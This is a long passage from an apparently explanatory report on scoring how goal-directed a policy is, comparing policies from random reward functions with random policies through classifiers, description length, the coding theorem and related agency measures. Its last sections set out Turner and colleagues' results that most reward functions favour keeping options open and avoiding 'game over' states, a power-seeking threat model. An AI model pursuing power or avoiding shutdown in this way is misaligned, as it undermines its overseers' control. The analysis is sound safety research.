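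Coverage is often easier to estimate than a share. The estimate needs only a sample of reward functions and, for each one, the policy's value and the optimal value, without a classifier. If the true coverage is 0.433, a sample of 1,000 reward functions gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. In large environments, though, a strict tolerance can make coverage so small that estimating it by counting becomes impractical again.

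### Intermediate baselines

A classifier can also fail because its task is too easy. If URS policies look nothing like UPS policies, p will be close to 0 or 1, where small errors in p change the score by a large factor. An output of 0.999 gives a score of 999 and 0.9999 gives 9,999, though both outputs distinguish the policies equally well.

*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) demonstrates the problem using two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other. With 10,000 samples, the classifier's estimate was far from the true ratio, and exponentially larger samples reduced the error only linearly. Across the paper's experiments, estimates usually became unreliable when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats. For URS and UPS, this divergence is the average natural logarithm of G over URS policies. It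 can't exceed the logarithm of the number of policies, which is 13.9 nats for ten states and four actions. For the Taxi game, with 500 states and six actions, the limit is 896 nats. By this rule of thumb, the problem shouldn't arise in the small environments, but it could in Taxi.

Xu and Rivera suggest dividing the comparison into easier steps. They want to compare UPS with uniform sparsity sampling (USS), which places rewards on only some of the states or transitions, and they use URS as a bridge:

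P(π | USS)/P(π | UPS) = P(π | USS)/P(π | URS) × P(π | URS)/P(π | UPS).

One classifier estimates each factor, and the URS probability cancels in the product. The ratio of URS to UPS measures how typical the policy is of reward maximisation in general, and the ratio of USS to URS measures how much more typical it is of sparse rewards.

The cancellation works only if URS, the intermediate procedure, gives the policy a positive probability. Suppose an environment has three states, A, B and C, and the system can move from any state to any state. If A has a negative reward and B and C have a reward of exactly zero, any policy that avoids A is optimal, including one that alternates between B and C. USS with state rewards can therefore return this alternating policy. URS never does, because alternating is dominated here, as it is for Swap. The direct ratio of USS to UPS is well defined, but one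 factor in the chain is infinite and the other is zero. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) uses the term "support-chasm" for distributions with so little overlap that their ratio is ill-defined.

Rhodes and colleagues use longer chains, and one of their methods suits policies well. It builds each intermediate example by taking some coordinates from one sample and the rest from another. For policies, this would mean replacing a URS policy's actions with random ones in some states, and in a few more states at each step. Every policy that URS can produce would have positive probability along the whole chain. The classifiers might still be inaccurate, because each one trains on policies from its own part of the chain but is used to rate policies from elsewhere. Rhodes and colleagues didn't find this to be a problem in their experiments, though they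 thought it needed more study.

Xu and Rivera also propose an intermediate procedure, uniform value sampling. It assigns every state a random value between −1 and 1, draws a reward function consistent with those values, and then draws an optimal policy for that reward function. The last step takes little computation because the optimal values are already known. A related idea, uniform trajectory sampling, starts from a random path through the environment and draws a reward function that makes the path optimal.

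Where uniform value sampling falls between URS and UPS depends on the environment. With state rewards, exactly one reward function fits any set of values, and the optimal policy always moves to the available state with the highest value. In the two-state environment, Go to 0 and Go to 1 therefore each have probability 1/2, as under URS. In the fork, T0 and the junction receive independent values, so each is higher half the time, and the same is true of T1 and T2. All four policies therefore have probability 1/4, as under UPS. The procedure makes a policy's choices consistent from one state to the next, but it doesn't account for the benefit of keeping options open, because it assigns the junction a value regardless of the states beyond it.

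With transition rewards, many reward functions fit the same values, and Xu and Rivera don't specify how to choose among them. The procedure can make any action in any state the best one by adjusting that action's reward. If it chose at random which action to make best in each state, it would reproduce UPS whatever the values were.

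## How a share of reward functions becomes a description length

A reward function can serve as a description of a policy, because anyone who knows the environment can recover the policy by optimizing the reward. If many reward functions lead to the same policy, a short message can specify one of them. The logarithm of the score G is the number of bits this message saves compared with listing the policy's actions.

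### Probabilities as message lengths

Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which of eight equally likely events happened, using only zeros and ones. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so the message takes three bits. Each event has probability 1/8, and −log₂(1/8) is 3.

If some events are more likely than others, the sender can save bits on average by giving the common ones shorter code words. No code word may be the beginning of another, or the receiver couldn't tell where a word ends. A word of length l therefore uses up a fraction 2⁻ˡ of all possible bit strings, namely those that begin with it. These fractions can't add up to more than one, so giving one event a short word means giving others longer ones. The average length is smallest when an event of probability p has a word of about −log₂ p bits.

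*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) calls this the ideal code length. Real code words contain a whole number of bits, so they can be slightly longer. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses a standard code with words of about 1 − log₂ p bits.

### Naming a policy by its reward function

Suppose the sender and receiver both know the environment and hold the same long list of reward functions, drawn at random from the reward prior. The list also records how to break ties. To communicate a policy, the sender sends the position of the first reward function on the list whose solution is that policy. The receiver solves that reward function and obtains the policy.

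If the policy's share is 1/1,000, it first appears at position 1,000 on average, and writing a number of that size takes about ten bits. In general, the message takes about −log₂(share) bits, plus a small overhead to mark where the number ends.

The sender could instead list the policy's action in every state, which takes |S| × log₂|A| bits. The number of bits saved by using the reward function is

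|S| × log₂|A| + log₂(share) = log₂(share × |A|^|S|) = log₂ G.

In the fork, only two states offer a choice, and each offers two actions, so the direct message takes 2 bits:

| First move | Share | Bits through a reward function | Bits saved (log₂ G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/6 | 2.585 | −0.585 |
| Right | 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.415 |

Using a reward function to describe a policy that goes left takes a longer message than naming the policy directly. A policy with a share of zero is not on the list, so no message of this kind can describe it.

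With ten states and four actions, the direct message takes 20 bits. Each doubling of the score saves one bit, so a score of 1,024 saves ten. The average score under UPS is 1, so at most one policy in 1,024 can score 1,024 or more. By the same reasoning, at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of policies can save k or more bits, whatever the environment and the reward prior.

### The average saving

If URS produces the policies, the average number of bits saved is

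Σ P(π | URS) × log₂[P(π | URS)/P(π | UPS)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from URS to UPS, measured in bits. It equals the length of the direct message minus the entropy of URS, which is the average of −log₂(share) over URS policies. In the fork, URS produces a policy that goes left a third of the time, so the entropy is

1/3 × 2.585 + 2/3 × 1.585 = 1.918 bits,

and the average saving is 2 − 1.918 = 0.082 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two procedures produce every policy equally often. Under UPS, the average saving in the fork is −0.085 bits.

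The divergence also measures how quickly evidence accumulates. At 0.082 bits per policy, an observer would need about 120 policies, each from a newly drawn reward function, to collect ten bits of evidence that URS produced them. In the two-state environment with state rewards, URS produces only Go to 0 and Go to 1, so each policy provides one bit and ten policies are enough.

### Adding up reward functions or picking the simplest

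The share adds up all the reward functions that make a policy optimal, whereas the simplicity repair requires only a single simple one. Suppose a prior gives each reward function a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the length of its description in bits. One reward function with a 10-bit description then contributes 2⁻¹⁰ to a policy's share, the same as 1,024 reward functions with 20-bit descriptions combined. A large share could therefore come from one simple reward function or from a great many complicated ones.

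Summing over reward functions never gives a longer code than using the best single one. If three reward functions with descriptions of 10, 11 and 11 bits all lead to the same policy, their weights add up to 2⁻⁹, so the sum gives a code of 9 bits, while the simplest reward function alone gives 10. Ruffini states the general result that a code mixing several models is longer than the best model's code by at most the number of bits needed to name that model.

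Picking the simplest explanation has a further weakness if the observer doesn't know how the system turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers pairs of a reward function and a planner, a procedure for choosing actions given a reward function. For a human policy, the simplest pairs that fit include degenerate ones. For any pair that fits, another pair of similar complexity with the opposite reward function also fits. The share avoids this ambiguity by assuming one planner, exact optimisation.

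### The coding theorem

For one special prior, adding up descriptions and picking the shortest give almost the same answer. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The algorithmic probability m(x) is the chance that the computer outputs x when it runs a program made of random bits. A program of length l has probability 2⁻ˡ, so m(x) is the sum of these probabilities over every program that outputs x. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974, is

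K(x) = −log₂ m(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that stays below some constant for every x.

Half of the theorem is easy, since the shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum. The other half rules out the case of 1,024 long descriptions with no short one. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) states that "if a string has many long descriptions it also has a short one". This is because a fixed program can estimate how probable each output is and assign shorter code words to more probable outputs. That program plus the code word for x is a short description of x.

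We can apply this to policies by giving every computable transition reward function R a weight of 2^(−K(R)). Given the environment, a fixed-length program can compute the optimal policy from its reward function, so the policy takes at most a constant number of bits more to describe than the reward function. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) draws a similar conclusion, that simple environments can't have complex optimal action sequences. Conversely, we can turn any description of a policy into a reward function of almost the same complexity by penalising every action the policy wouldn't take. The simplest reward function for a policy is therefore about as complex as the policy, and the policy's share is 2^(−K(π)) up to a constant factor.

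Using the universal prior in the numerator of G is a problem because the score would measure only how far a program can compress the policy. In a large environment, the policy "take the first-listed action in every state" would have a very high score even if that action achieved nothing.

### Volume as precision

URS uses a continuous prior, so each individual reward function has probability zero and would take infinitely many bits to specify exactly. But the sender only needs to specify the rewards precisely enough to stay inside the policy's cone, which takes −log₂(share) bits.

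In the Swap example, γ is 0.5 and the four transition rewards are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each reward in Swap's contrived reward function can shift by up to 0.25 in either direction without making Swap suboptimal, so the sender has to specify each one to within a window 0.5 wide, a quarter of its range. This takes 2 bits per reward, or 8 bits in total.

The full cone of reward functions that make Swap optimal is much larger than this block. If the two moves earn rewards b and c, Swap is optimal when staying in state 0 earns at most (2b + c)/3 and staying in state 1 earns at most (b + 2c)/3. Averaging over b and c gives a share of 31/108, or 28.7 per cent, which corresponds to 1.8 bits.

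The difference grows with the size of the environment. With ten states, four actions and γ at 0.9, there are 40 rewards, and each can shift by only 0.05. Placing all of them in their windows takes 173 bits, while naming the policy takes only 20. The blocks for all million or so policies together fill about 2⁻¹⁵³ of reward space, so contrived reward functions of this kind contribute almost nothing to any policy's share.

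### A simple reward function with little volume

A reward function can be easy to state and still occupy a tiny part of reward space. For example, a system in a corridor of ten states might be able to stay or step right in each of the first nine states, but only stay in the last. There are 2⁹ = 512 policies, so naming one directly takes 9 bits.

The policy that always steps right is optimal for a reward of 1 in the last state and 0 everywhere else, whatever the discount rate γ, as long as it is above zero. Naming the rewarded state takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If the state rewards are instead independent draws from a uniform distribution, the policy's share in a corridor of n states is

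(1/n!) × the product of (1 − γʲ)/(1 − γ) for j from 1 to n − 1.

For ten states, this gives:

| Discount rate γ | Share | Bits through a random reward function | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 in 3,628,800 | 21.8 | −12.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 24,500 | 14.6 | −5.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 59 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Close to 1 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

When γ is close to 1, the policy is optimal whenever the last state has the highest reward, so volume and simplicity agree. When γ is close to 0, the system looks only one step ahead, and the rewards must increase along the whole corridor. At γ = 0.5, the simple reward function still makes the policy optimal, but a small change to the rewards can break this. If the other rewards remain at zero, a reward above 1/256 in the first state makes staying there better. Xu and Rivera use sparse rewards as a stand-in for simplicity, which gives more weight to reward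 functions like this one.

### Agents and devices

The number of bits saved also depends on the alternative description. G's alternative is a plain list of actions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a more flexible one. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A thermostat is about equally simple to explain either way, as "if it is too cold, start heating" or as "keep the temperature near the setting". A mechanical description of the neural network in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short.

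Their method applies to an observed sequence of actions and doesn't require the whole policy. They calculate two probabilities for the sequence:

- The agent probability, M_g, is a weighted sum over utility functions. Each term is the probability that a system would take these actions if it usually chose the best action for that utility function and sometimes erred.
- The device probability, M_d, is a weighted sum over rules that map inputs directly to actions.

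If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g/(M_g + M_d). This is the formula p = G/(G + 1) with M_g/M_d in place of G. Xu and Rivera point out the parallel, describe UPS as a rough approximation to the device sum, and call the original definition more elegant.

Orseau and colleagues write the weight of a utility function u as 2^(−λl(u)), where l(u) is the length of its description and λ is a constant. They use equal weights for a finite set of goals and λ = 1 for a universal prior. If the sum over devices includes every program, some of those programs contain a general interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Penalising devices for computation time weakens this effect. But agents then have the advantage, because they aren't penalised for the computation needed to find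 their optimal actions, and almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on goals by setting λ = 2.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a possible goal, so naming a goal takes 2 bits. A device chose its move from its previous move and the type of cell in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves each, so naming a deterministic rule takes 48 bits. This table gives the cost of each path, converted to bits:

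| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The inefficient path still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. For the random path, a plain list of 100 choices among four moves would take 200 bits, slightly less than either description.

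The result can depend on which goals the prior allows. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing it as a device took 93 bits. Describing it as an agent with a fixed goal took 133 bits, but describing it as an agent that could change its goal took only 44.

### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a measure based on the best single goal. In Xu and Rivera's notation it is

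g(π) = sup over (u, M) of [min K(π′) − K(u, M)].

Here u is a utility function and M is a universal computer that determines the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π under those beliefs. A policy π therefore scores high when there is a goal that is simple to state but that no simple policy pursues as well as π does.

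For example, suppose u and M together take 100 bits to describe, π takes 1,000, and the shortest policy that does at least as well takes 700. This pair gives π a value of 700 − 100 = 600, and g(π) is the highest value that any pair gives. Useless complications in π don't raise the measure, because the shortest policy can leave them out. A contrived utility function that rewards exactly what π does takes about as many bits as π, so it gives π a value of about zero. Kosoy interprets g(π) as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. It is infinite for AIXI, an idealised agent that no program can implement.

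When γ is close to 1, the policy that always steps right in the corridor has a G score of 51, but Kosoy's measure would be close to zero because "always step right" is already a very short program. A plain list of actions takes 9 bits for any policy in the corridor, however regular, so the savings G measures for the reward function could also come from a simple rule.

However, comparing programs creates a different difficulty, because a short program can solve any reward function in a finite MDP. The best policy therefore takes at most a constant number of bits more than its utility function, and Kosoy's measure can't exceed that constant if the environment is given. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues similarly, in the general setting, that a program that explicitly searches for good actions can be both short and highly capable, and so might score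 low. Kosoy agrees that the point is important and expects the current definition to be only a toy model. A realistic version would count computation as well as program length.

### Does random reward sampling favour simple policies?

The coding theorem doesn't apply to URS, but uniform sampling could still favour simple policies. Dingle and colleagues found such a tendency, which they call simplicity bias, in several maps from inputs to outputs. They fed random inputs into models of RNA folding, circadian rhythms, financial trading and plant growth. Complex outputs were exponentially less likely, in line with the bound

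P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of complexity from a compression algorithm, and a and b are constants that depend on the map.

Part of their argument also applies to the map from reward functions to optimal policies. If we round the rewards to a fine grid, a fixed program can list every reward function, find the optimal policies for each, and tabulate each policy's share. A code word of about 1 − log₂(share) bits then identifies the policy. A policy with a large share therefore has a short description for someone who already knows the environment, apart from the constant length of the program. The program is probably longer than a 20-bit policy, so the result is informative only in large environments.

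Dingle and colleagues require the map to be much simpler than its outputs in order to remove the reference to the environment. Randomly generated environments don't meet this condition. With ten states and four actions, a random table of deterministic transitions takes about 133 bits (40 × log₂ 10) to describe, while a policy takes 20 bits. Action names are also arbitrary in such an environment. Shuffling them separately in each state changes which policy looks like "always take action 1" without changing any policy's share, so the share can't systematically depend on how regular the list of actions looks.

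Dingle and colleagues describe a map that fails for the same reason. It multiplies an input by a 32 × 32 matrix of random entries, each 1 or −1, and records only whether each result is negative. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. When they built matrices by shifting one row repeatedly, simplicity bias appeared only if that row was simple. Ng and Russell's optimality condition also multiplies the rewards by a matrix and checks signs, although its matrix changes with the policy.

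Simplicity bias also requires some outputs to be far more likely than others. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) suggest in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* that the ratio of the largest probability to the smallest should typically exceed the number of outputs. In the fork, with γ close to 1, the ratio is 2, which is less than the number of policies, four. When Xu and Rivera solved 10,000 random reward functions in less structured random environments, the most common policy appeared only one to three times.

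The corridor is simple and, when γ is close to 0, strongly biased, but its two simplest policies, always stepping right and always staying, have the smallest shares, at 1 in 3,628,800 each. The two most common policies, with shares of about 1 in 72 each, alternate between staying and stepping from one state to the next. This is consistent with the bound, which limits only how likely complex outputs can be. Alaskandarani and Dingle found simple but improbable outputs in essentially every map they studied. A universal computer always has a short program for a simple output, but a more limited map may have no correspondingly common input. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. The corridor fits this pattern, since always stepping right requires the ten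 rewards to be in increasing order.

Even where simplicity bias exists, complexity is an imperfect guide to probability. Alaskandarani and Dingle tried to use complexity alone to predict which of two outputs was more likely. When they chose the outputs uniformly, they were right 63 to 80 per cent of the time across four maps, against 50 per cent for guessing. Large grids are a more promising place than random environments to look for simplicity bias in optimal policies. A policy for the Taxi game takes 1,292 bits to list, and it would take more in a larger grid, while the rules of the game would stay almost the same length.

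## How the environment decides which policies score high

If each state is a separate problem, solving a random reward function produces the same mix of policies as choosing actions at random, and every policy scores 1. If the choices in different states all affect the same few outcomes, a handful of policies can score very high while the rest score 0.

### Environments where every policy scores 1

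In Xu and Rivera's definition of URS, every combination of a state, an action and a next state gets its own independent reward. Suppose the environment is deterministic and γ is 0, so that only the next reward counts. The optimal action in each state is then the one with the largest immediate reward. All |A| actions are equally likely to have it, and rewards in different states are independent. Every policy is therefore optimal for a 1/|A|^|S| share of reward functions. This equals its UPS probability, so every policy scores 1.

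The same happens at any discount rate if actions don't affect where the system goes next. For example, a machine might show a fixed sequence of screens and pay an amount that depends on the screen and the button pressed. Because the sequence is fixed, the best button is always the one with the largest immediate payment.

With state rewards, a low discount rate is not enough to make every policy score 1, because a state's reward affects every choice that could lead to that state. In the two-state environment, both choices depend on whether r₀ or r₁ is larger, so Go to 0 and Go to 1 each score 2 at every discount rate above zero.

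Far-sighted planning doesn't guarantee unequal scores either. Suppose the system starts at the top of a tree and moves left or right twice, ending in one of four terminal states, A or B on the left and C or D on the right. Only the terminal states carry rewards, which are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. A policy specifies a choice at each of the three branching points, so there are eight policies. The policy that goes left at the top, and would choose A over B and C over D, is optimal if A is the best of the four and C is better than D. This has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, so the policy, like the other seven by symmetry, scores 1.

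The other seven policies also score 1, and so does every policy in a larger tree if all the branches have the same length and the same number of options at each level. Swapping the branches below a junction produces the same tree with the rewards rearranged, and every arrangement is equally likely because the rewards are drawn independently from one distribution. A series of such swaps can turn any policy into any other, so every policy is optimal for the same fraction of reward functions.

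The fork is a tree of this kind with one junction missing. Its scores are 2/3 and 4/3 only because it has one terminal state on the left and two on the right.

### Choices that have to agree

No two choices in the tree can contradict each other, because only one path leads to each terminal state. Contradictions become possible when several states lead to the same outcomes. Suppose there are n starting states, each with direct access to the same m terminal states, and the rewards are independent state rewards. Whichever terminal state has the highest reward is the best choice from every start. Only the m policies that always pick the same terminal state can be optimal, and each has a share of 1/m. The UPS probability of any policy is 1/mⁿ, so these policies score

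(1/m) × mⁿ = mⁿ⁻¹,

and all other policies score 0.

With five starts and four terminal states, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 policies. Four of them score 256 and the other 1,020 score 0. Listing a policy's five choices takes 10 bits, while naming the best terminal state takes 2, so describing one of the four by its reward function saves 8 bits. The two-state environment with state rewards is the case n = m = 2, where Go to 0 and Go to 1 each score 2.

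The score drops sharply when a policy's choices don't all agree. A policy that picks the same terminal state from four of the five starts scores 0, the same as one that scatters its choices. The near-optimal version of the score would give the first policy a score above 0, since its one odd choice loses little reward when the two terminal states have similar rewards.

Transition rewards also soften the contrast, because each start then has its own rewards for moving to each terminal state. These differ from start to start, while the rewards for remaining in a terminal state are common to all. For two starts, two terminal states and normally distributed rewards with mean zero, a policy that picks the same terminal state from both starts scores

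1 + (2/π) arcsin ρ, where ρ = γ²/(γ² + (1 − γ)²).

Here ρ is the correlation between the comparisons that the two starts make. The scores are:

| Discount rate γ | Same terminal state from both starts | Different terminal states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Close to 1 | 2 | 0 |

As γ rises, the common rewards come to dominate, and the two choices change from independent to identical.

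### Averaging over environments

Agreement between choices depends on what the actions do, which their names don't reveal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) make this precise in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, where they set out to measure how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. They fix a reward function and treat the environment as unknown, with all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely. They prove that, for any state reward that isn't constant, each deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in the same volume of environments.

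The proof compares two policies, π and π′:

1. Take any environment. In each state where π and π′ choose different actions, swap the transition probabilities of those two actions, and leave everything else unchanged.
2. In the new environment, π′ produces exactly the movements that π produced in the old one. With state rewards, a policy's value depends only on these movements, so π′ now has the value that π had before.
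3. Every other policy also has a counterpart with the same value in the new environment. If π was optimal in the old environment, π′ is therefore optimal in the new one.
4. The swap only exchanges coordinates in the space of environments, and doing it twice restores the original. It therefore maps the environments where π is optimal onto those where π′ is optimal without changing their volume.

Harwood and colleagues also show that the environments in which two policies tie have zero volume. For discounted rewards, the difference in value between two policies is a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because the two policies disagree in some state, and we can build an environment where π's action there leads straight to the best state while all other actions lead to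 a random one. The regions for different policies therefore fill the whole space, and each takes up a fraction 1/|A|^|S| of it.

In the original two-state environment, action a leads to state 0 and action b leads to state 1. If only state 1 carries a reward, the optimal list of actions is b in both states. If we swap the effects of the actions in state 0, the optimal list becomes a in state 0 and b in state 1, which was the policy Stay in the original environment. Swapping or keeping the effects in each state gives four versions of the environment, and under this reward each of the four possible lists is optimal in exactly one version.

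The theorem holds for each reward function separately, so it also holds on average over any continuous prior on state rewards that doesn't depend on the environment. Every policy's share, averaged over environments, is 1/|A|^|S|. This equals its UPS probability, so every policy's average score is 1.

Scores in any one environment can still be far from 1. Every list of actions scores 2 in two of the four versions of the two-state environment and 0 in the other two. An observer who sees the list without knowing what the actions do can't tell which score applies, so the best estimate of the probability that the list came from URS is 1/2. A classifier trained on many such environments needs information about what the actions do, such as whether an action leaves the system in the same state.

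Harwood and colleagues express their result in bits. Someone who knows the reward function learns |S| × log₂|A| bits about the environment from the optimal policy, which is 20 bits for ten states and four actions. Someone who knows only the reward prior learns that amount minus the average entropy of URS, which equals the average number of bits saved by describing URS policies through reward functions. In the two-state environment, someone who knows that state 1 carries the reward can identify which of the four versions they are in from the optimal policy, and so learns 2 bits. Someone who doesn't know the reward can only narrow the four versions down to two, and so learns 1 bit, which matches the average saving.

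The theorem covers only state rewards and deterministic policies without memory. It fails for a fixed transition reward, since a reward for taking action a in every state favours a. But the average result still holds under URS, because swapping the rewards of two actions along with their effects leaves the prior unchanged.

Giving all transition probabilities equal weight also excludes most of the structure in the earlier examples, because every action then almost always has some chance of leading to every state, and terminal states and one-way moves have probability zero. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any prior over environments that stays the same when actions are relabelled. The averaging argument therefore also applies to a collection of forks in which the labels "left" and "right" are shuffled at random. Each list of labels has an average score of 1 across the collection,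 even though every fork contains scores of 2/3 and 4/3.

### Scores in randomly generated environments

The theorem leaves open how much scores vary within a typical random environment. Some evidence comes from a test in which Xu and Rivera solved 10,000 random reward functions and the most common policy appeared one to three times. They drew the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities that add up to one, and described the resulting distribution of policies as roughly uniform. Making the rewards sparser didn't make the distribution less uniform. They found a similar but slightly weaker result in random deterministic MDPs, where each action leads to one randomly chosen state.

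Neither their paper nor *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* gives the size of these MDPs. If it was the same as in their main classifier experiment, with ten states and four actions, there were 1,048,576 policies. The 10,000 draws form 49,995,000 pairs. If every policy were equally likely, each pair would match with probability 1/1,048,576, so the expected number of matching pairs would be about 48. A policy would be drawn three times in only about one run in seven, so the most common policy would usually appear twice.

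A maximum of one appearance per policy would be nearly impossible at this size. The chance that 10,000 uniform draws all differ is about 2 in 10²¹, and it is smaller under any other distribution. Either some of the MDPs were larger or the lower end of the reported range isn't meant literally. With 13 states and four actions, 10,000 uniform draws would all differ almost half the time.

The highest count is also a weak test of uniformity. This table shows what 10,000 draws would give under several distributions of scores, again for ten states and four actions:

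| Distribution of scores | Expected coinciding pairs | Typical highest count |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy scores 1 | 48 | 2 |
| Half score 2, the rest 0 | 95 | 2 or 3 |
| One fifth score 5, the rest 0 | 238 | 3 |
| One hundredth score 100, the rest 0 | 4,768 | 6 or 7 |

A highest count of three could occur even if four fifths of all policies were never optimal. But it rules out the kind of concentration in the shared-terminals example, where all the probability falls on fewer than one policy in 200. The number of coinciding pairs would be more informative, because its expected value is 48 times the average score of URS policies. With about 48 pairs, the random error would be around 15 per cent.

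We can still expect nearly uniform results in such environments. When every action can lead to every state, the expected value of the next state is an average over all ten states, so it is similar for different actions. The immediate reward, however, is drawn separately for each action. If the Dirichlet distribution is flat, giving all sets of transition probabilities equal weight, and γ is 0.9, a rough calculation suggests that immediate rewards vary between actions more than five times as much as expected future values do. The choices in different states are therefore almost independent of each other, as they are when γ is 0.

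In a random deterministic MDP, each action leads to a single state, so there is no averaging and the value of the destination matters more. If two states can reach the same good destination, an optimal policy will tend to go there from both, which may explain why the result was weaker in these MDPs. Xu and Rivera did, however, find a difference between URS and UPS in deterministic MDPs where every state has an action that keeps the system in that state.

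### Why keeping options open is often optimal

Turner and colleagues use the optimality probability of actions to study the advantage of having more options, as in the fork. Apart from ties, an action's optimality probability is the sum of the shares of all policies that take it. Under UPS, the policies that take a given action have a total probability of 1/|A|, so their average score is the action's optimality probability multiplied by |A|. In the fork, when γ is close to 1, going right has an optimality probability of 2/3, so the policies that go right have an average score of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

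If going left leads to a choice among a terminal states and going right to a choice among b, with independent rewards and γ close to 1, the scores are

2a/(a + b) for policies that go left, and 2b/(a + b) for policies that go right.

With one terminal state on the left and 99 on the right, going left scores 0.02 and going right scores 1.98. A single choice between two actions can't raise the average score above 2, or one bit, however large the imbalance.

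Larger effects need several such choices. In the corridor of ten states, when γ is close to 1, stepping right is optimal if any state ahead is better than the current one. The probability of this is 9/10 in the first state, 8/9 in the second, and so on down to 1/2 in the ninth. These events are independent, so the probability that always stepping right is optimal is their product, 1/10, which gives that policy its score of 51.

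Turner and colleagues prove their general results by rearranging rewards. Suppose we add a state L between the start and T0 in the fork, so that both directions take two steps to reach a terminal state. The left side now has L and T0, and the right side has the junction J, T1 and T2. The right side contains a copy of the left, with J in place of L and T1 in place of T0, plus T2 as an extra option.

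If a reward function makes going left strictly better, then exchanging the rewards of L and J, and those of T0 and T1, makes going right strictly better. After the exchange, going right can collect everything that going left collected before, while going left collects only what the path through J to T1 collected before, which was worth less. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Some reward functions that favour right because of T2 have no partner that favours left. For example, if only T2 carries a positive reward, going right is better both before and after the exchange.

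This argument works at every discount rate because the matching states come at the same time on both sides. In the original fork, going right takes an extra step, and the argument fails for values of γ between 0 and 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, going right is still optimal more often, with probability 1/2 + γ/6. But suppose γ is 0.5 and the five states have the rewards 16, 15, 13, 9 and 1 in some order. Going left is then optimal in 70 of the 120 possible orders, and going right in 50. The junction is likely to have a much lower reward than T0, and at this discount rate, having a choice between T1 and T2 often doesn't make up for that.

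Turner and colleagues also give an example in which most reward functions do not favour the route to greater power. They define a state's power as the average, over reward functions, of the best value attainable from it, so a few reward functions with very large gains can raise the average even if most favour another route.

When γ is 1 and only the long-run average reward counts, a delay does not lower that average. Turner and colleagues' results for this case require only a match between the sets of long-run outcomes the system can reach, so they apply to more environments. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding immediate death, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring. The result concerns where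 an optimal policy ends up, so a robot with such a policy will probably not stop for good in the exact centre of a room, but it may well pass through it.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues define "most" using orbits. The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is the set of all distributions obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. One action is optimal more often than another for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members give the first action a strictly higher optimality probability than the second as give it a strictly lower one.

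The starting distribution can also be a single known reward function, and the orbit is then the set of its rearrangements. In the fork with the added state L, suppose one of the six states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. Going right is strictly better in three of the six rearrangements (reward in J, T1 or T2), going left is strictly better in two (L or T0), and they tie when the reward is in the starting state.

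If the state rewards are independent draws from one distribution, permuting the states leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. A result that holds for "most" of the orbit then holds for that prior, and the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal under it. Turner and colleagues' results therefore apply directly to the score when URS uses state rewards.

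The definition guarantees only that at least as many rearrangements favour the action as oppose it. It doesn't specify how large the majority is, and it counts every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice, since designers try to specify good reward functions. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives lower bounds on the size of the majority, and these bounds grow with the amount of power at stake.

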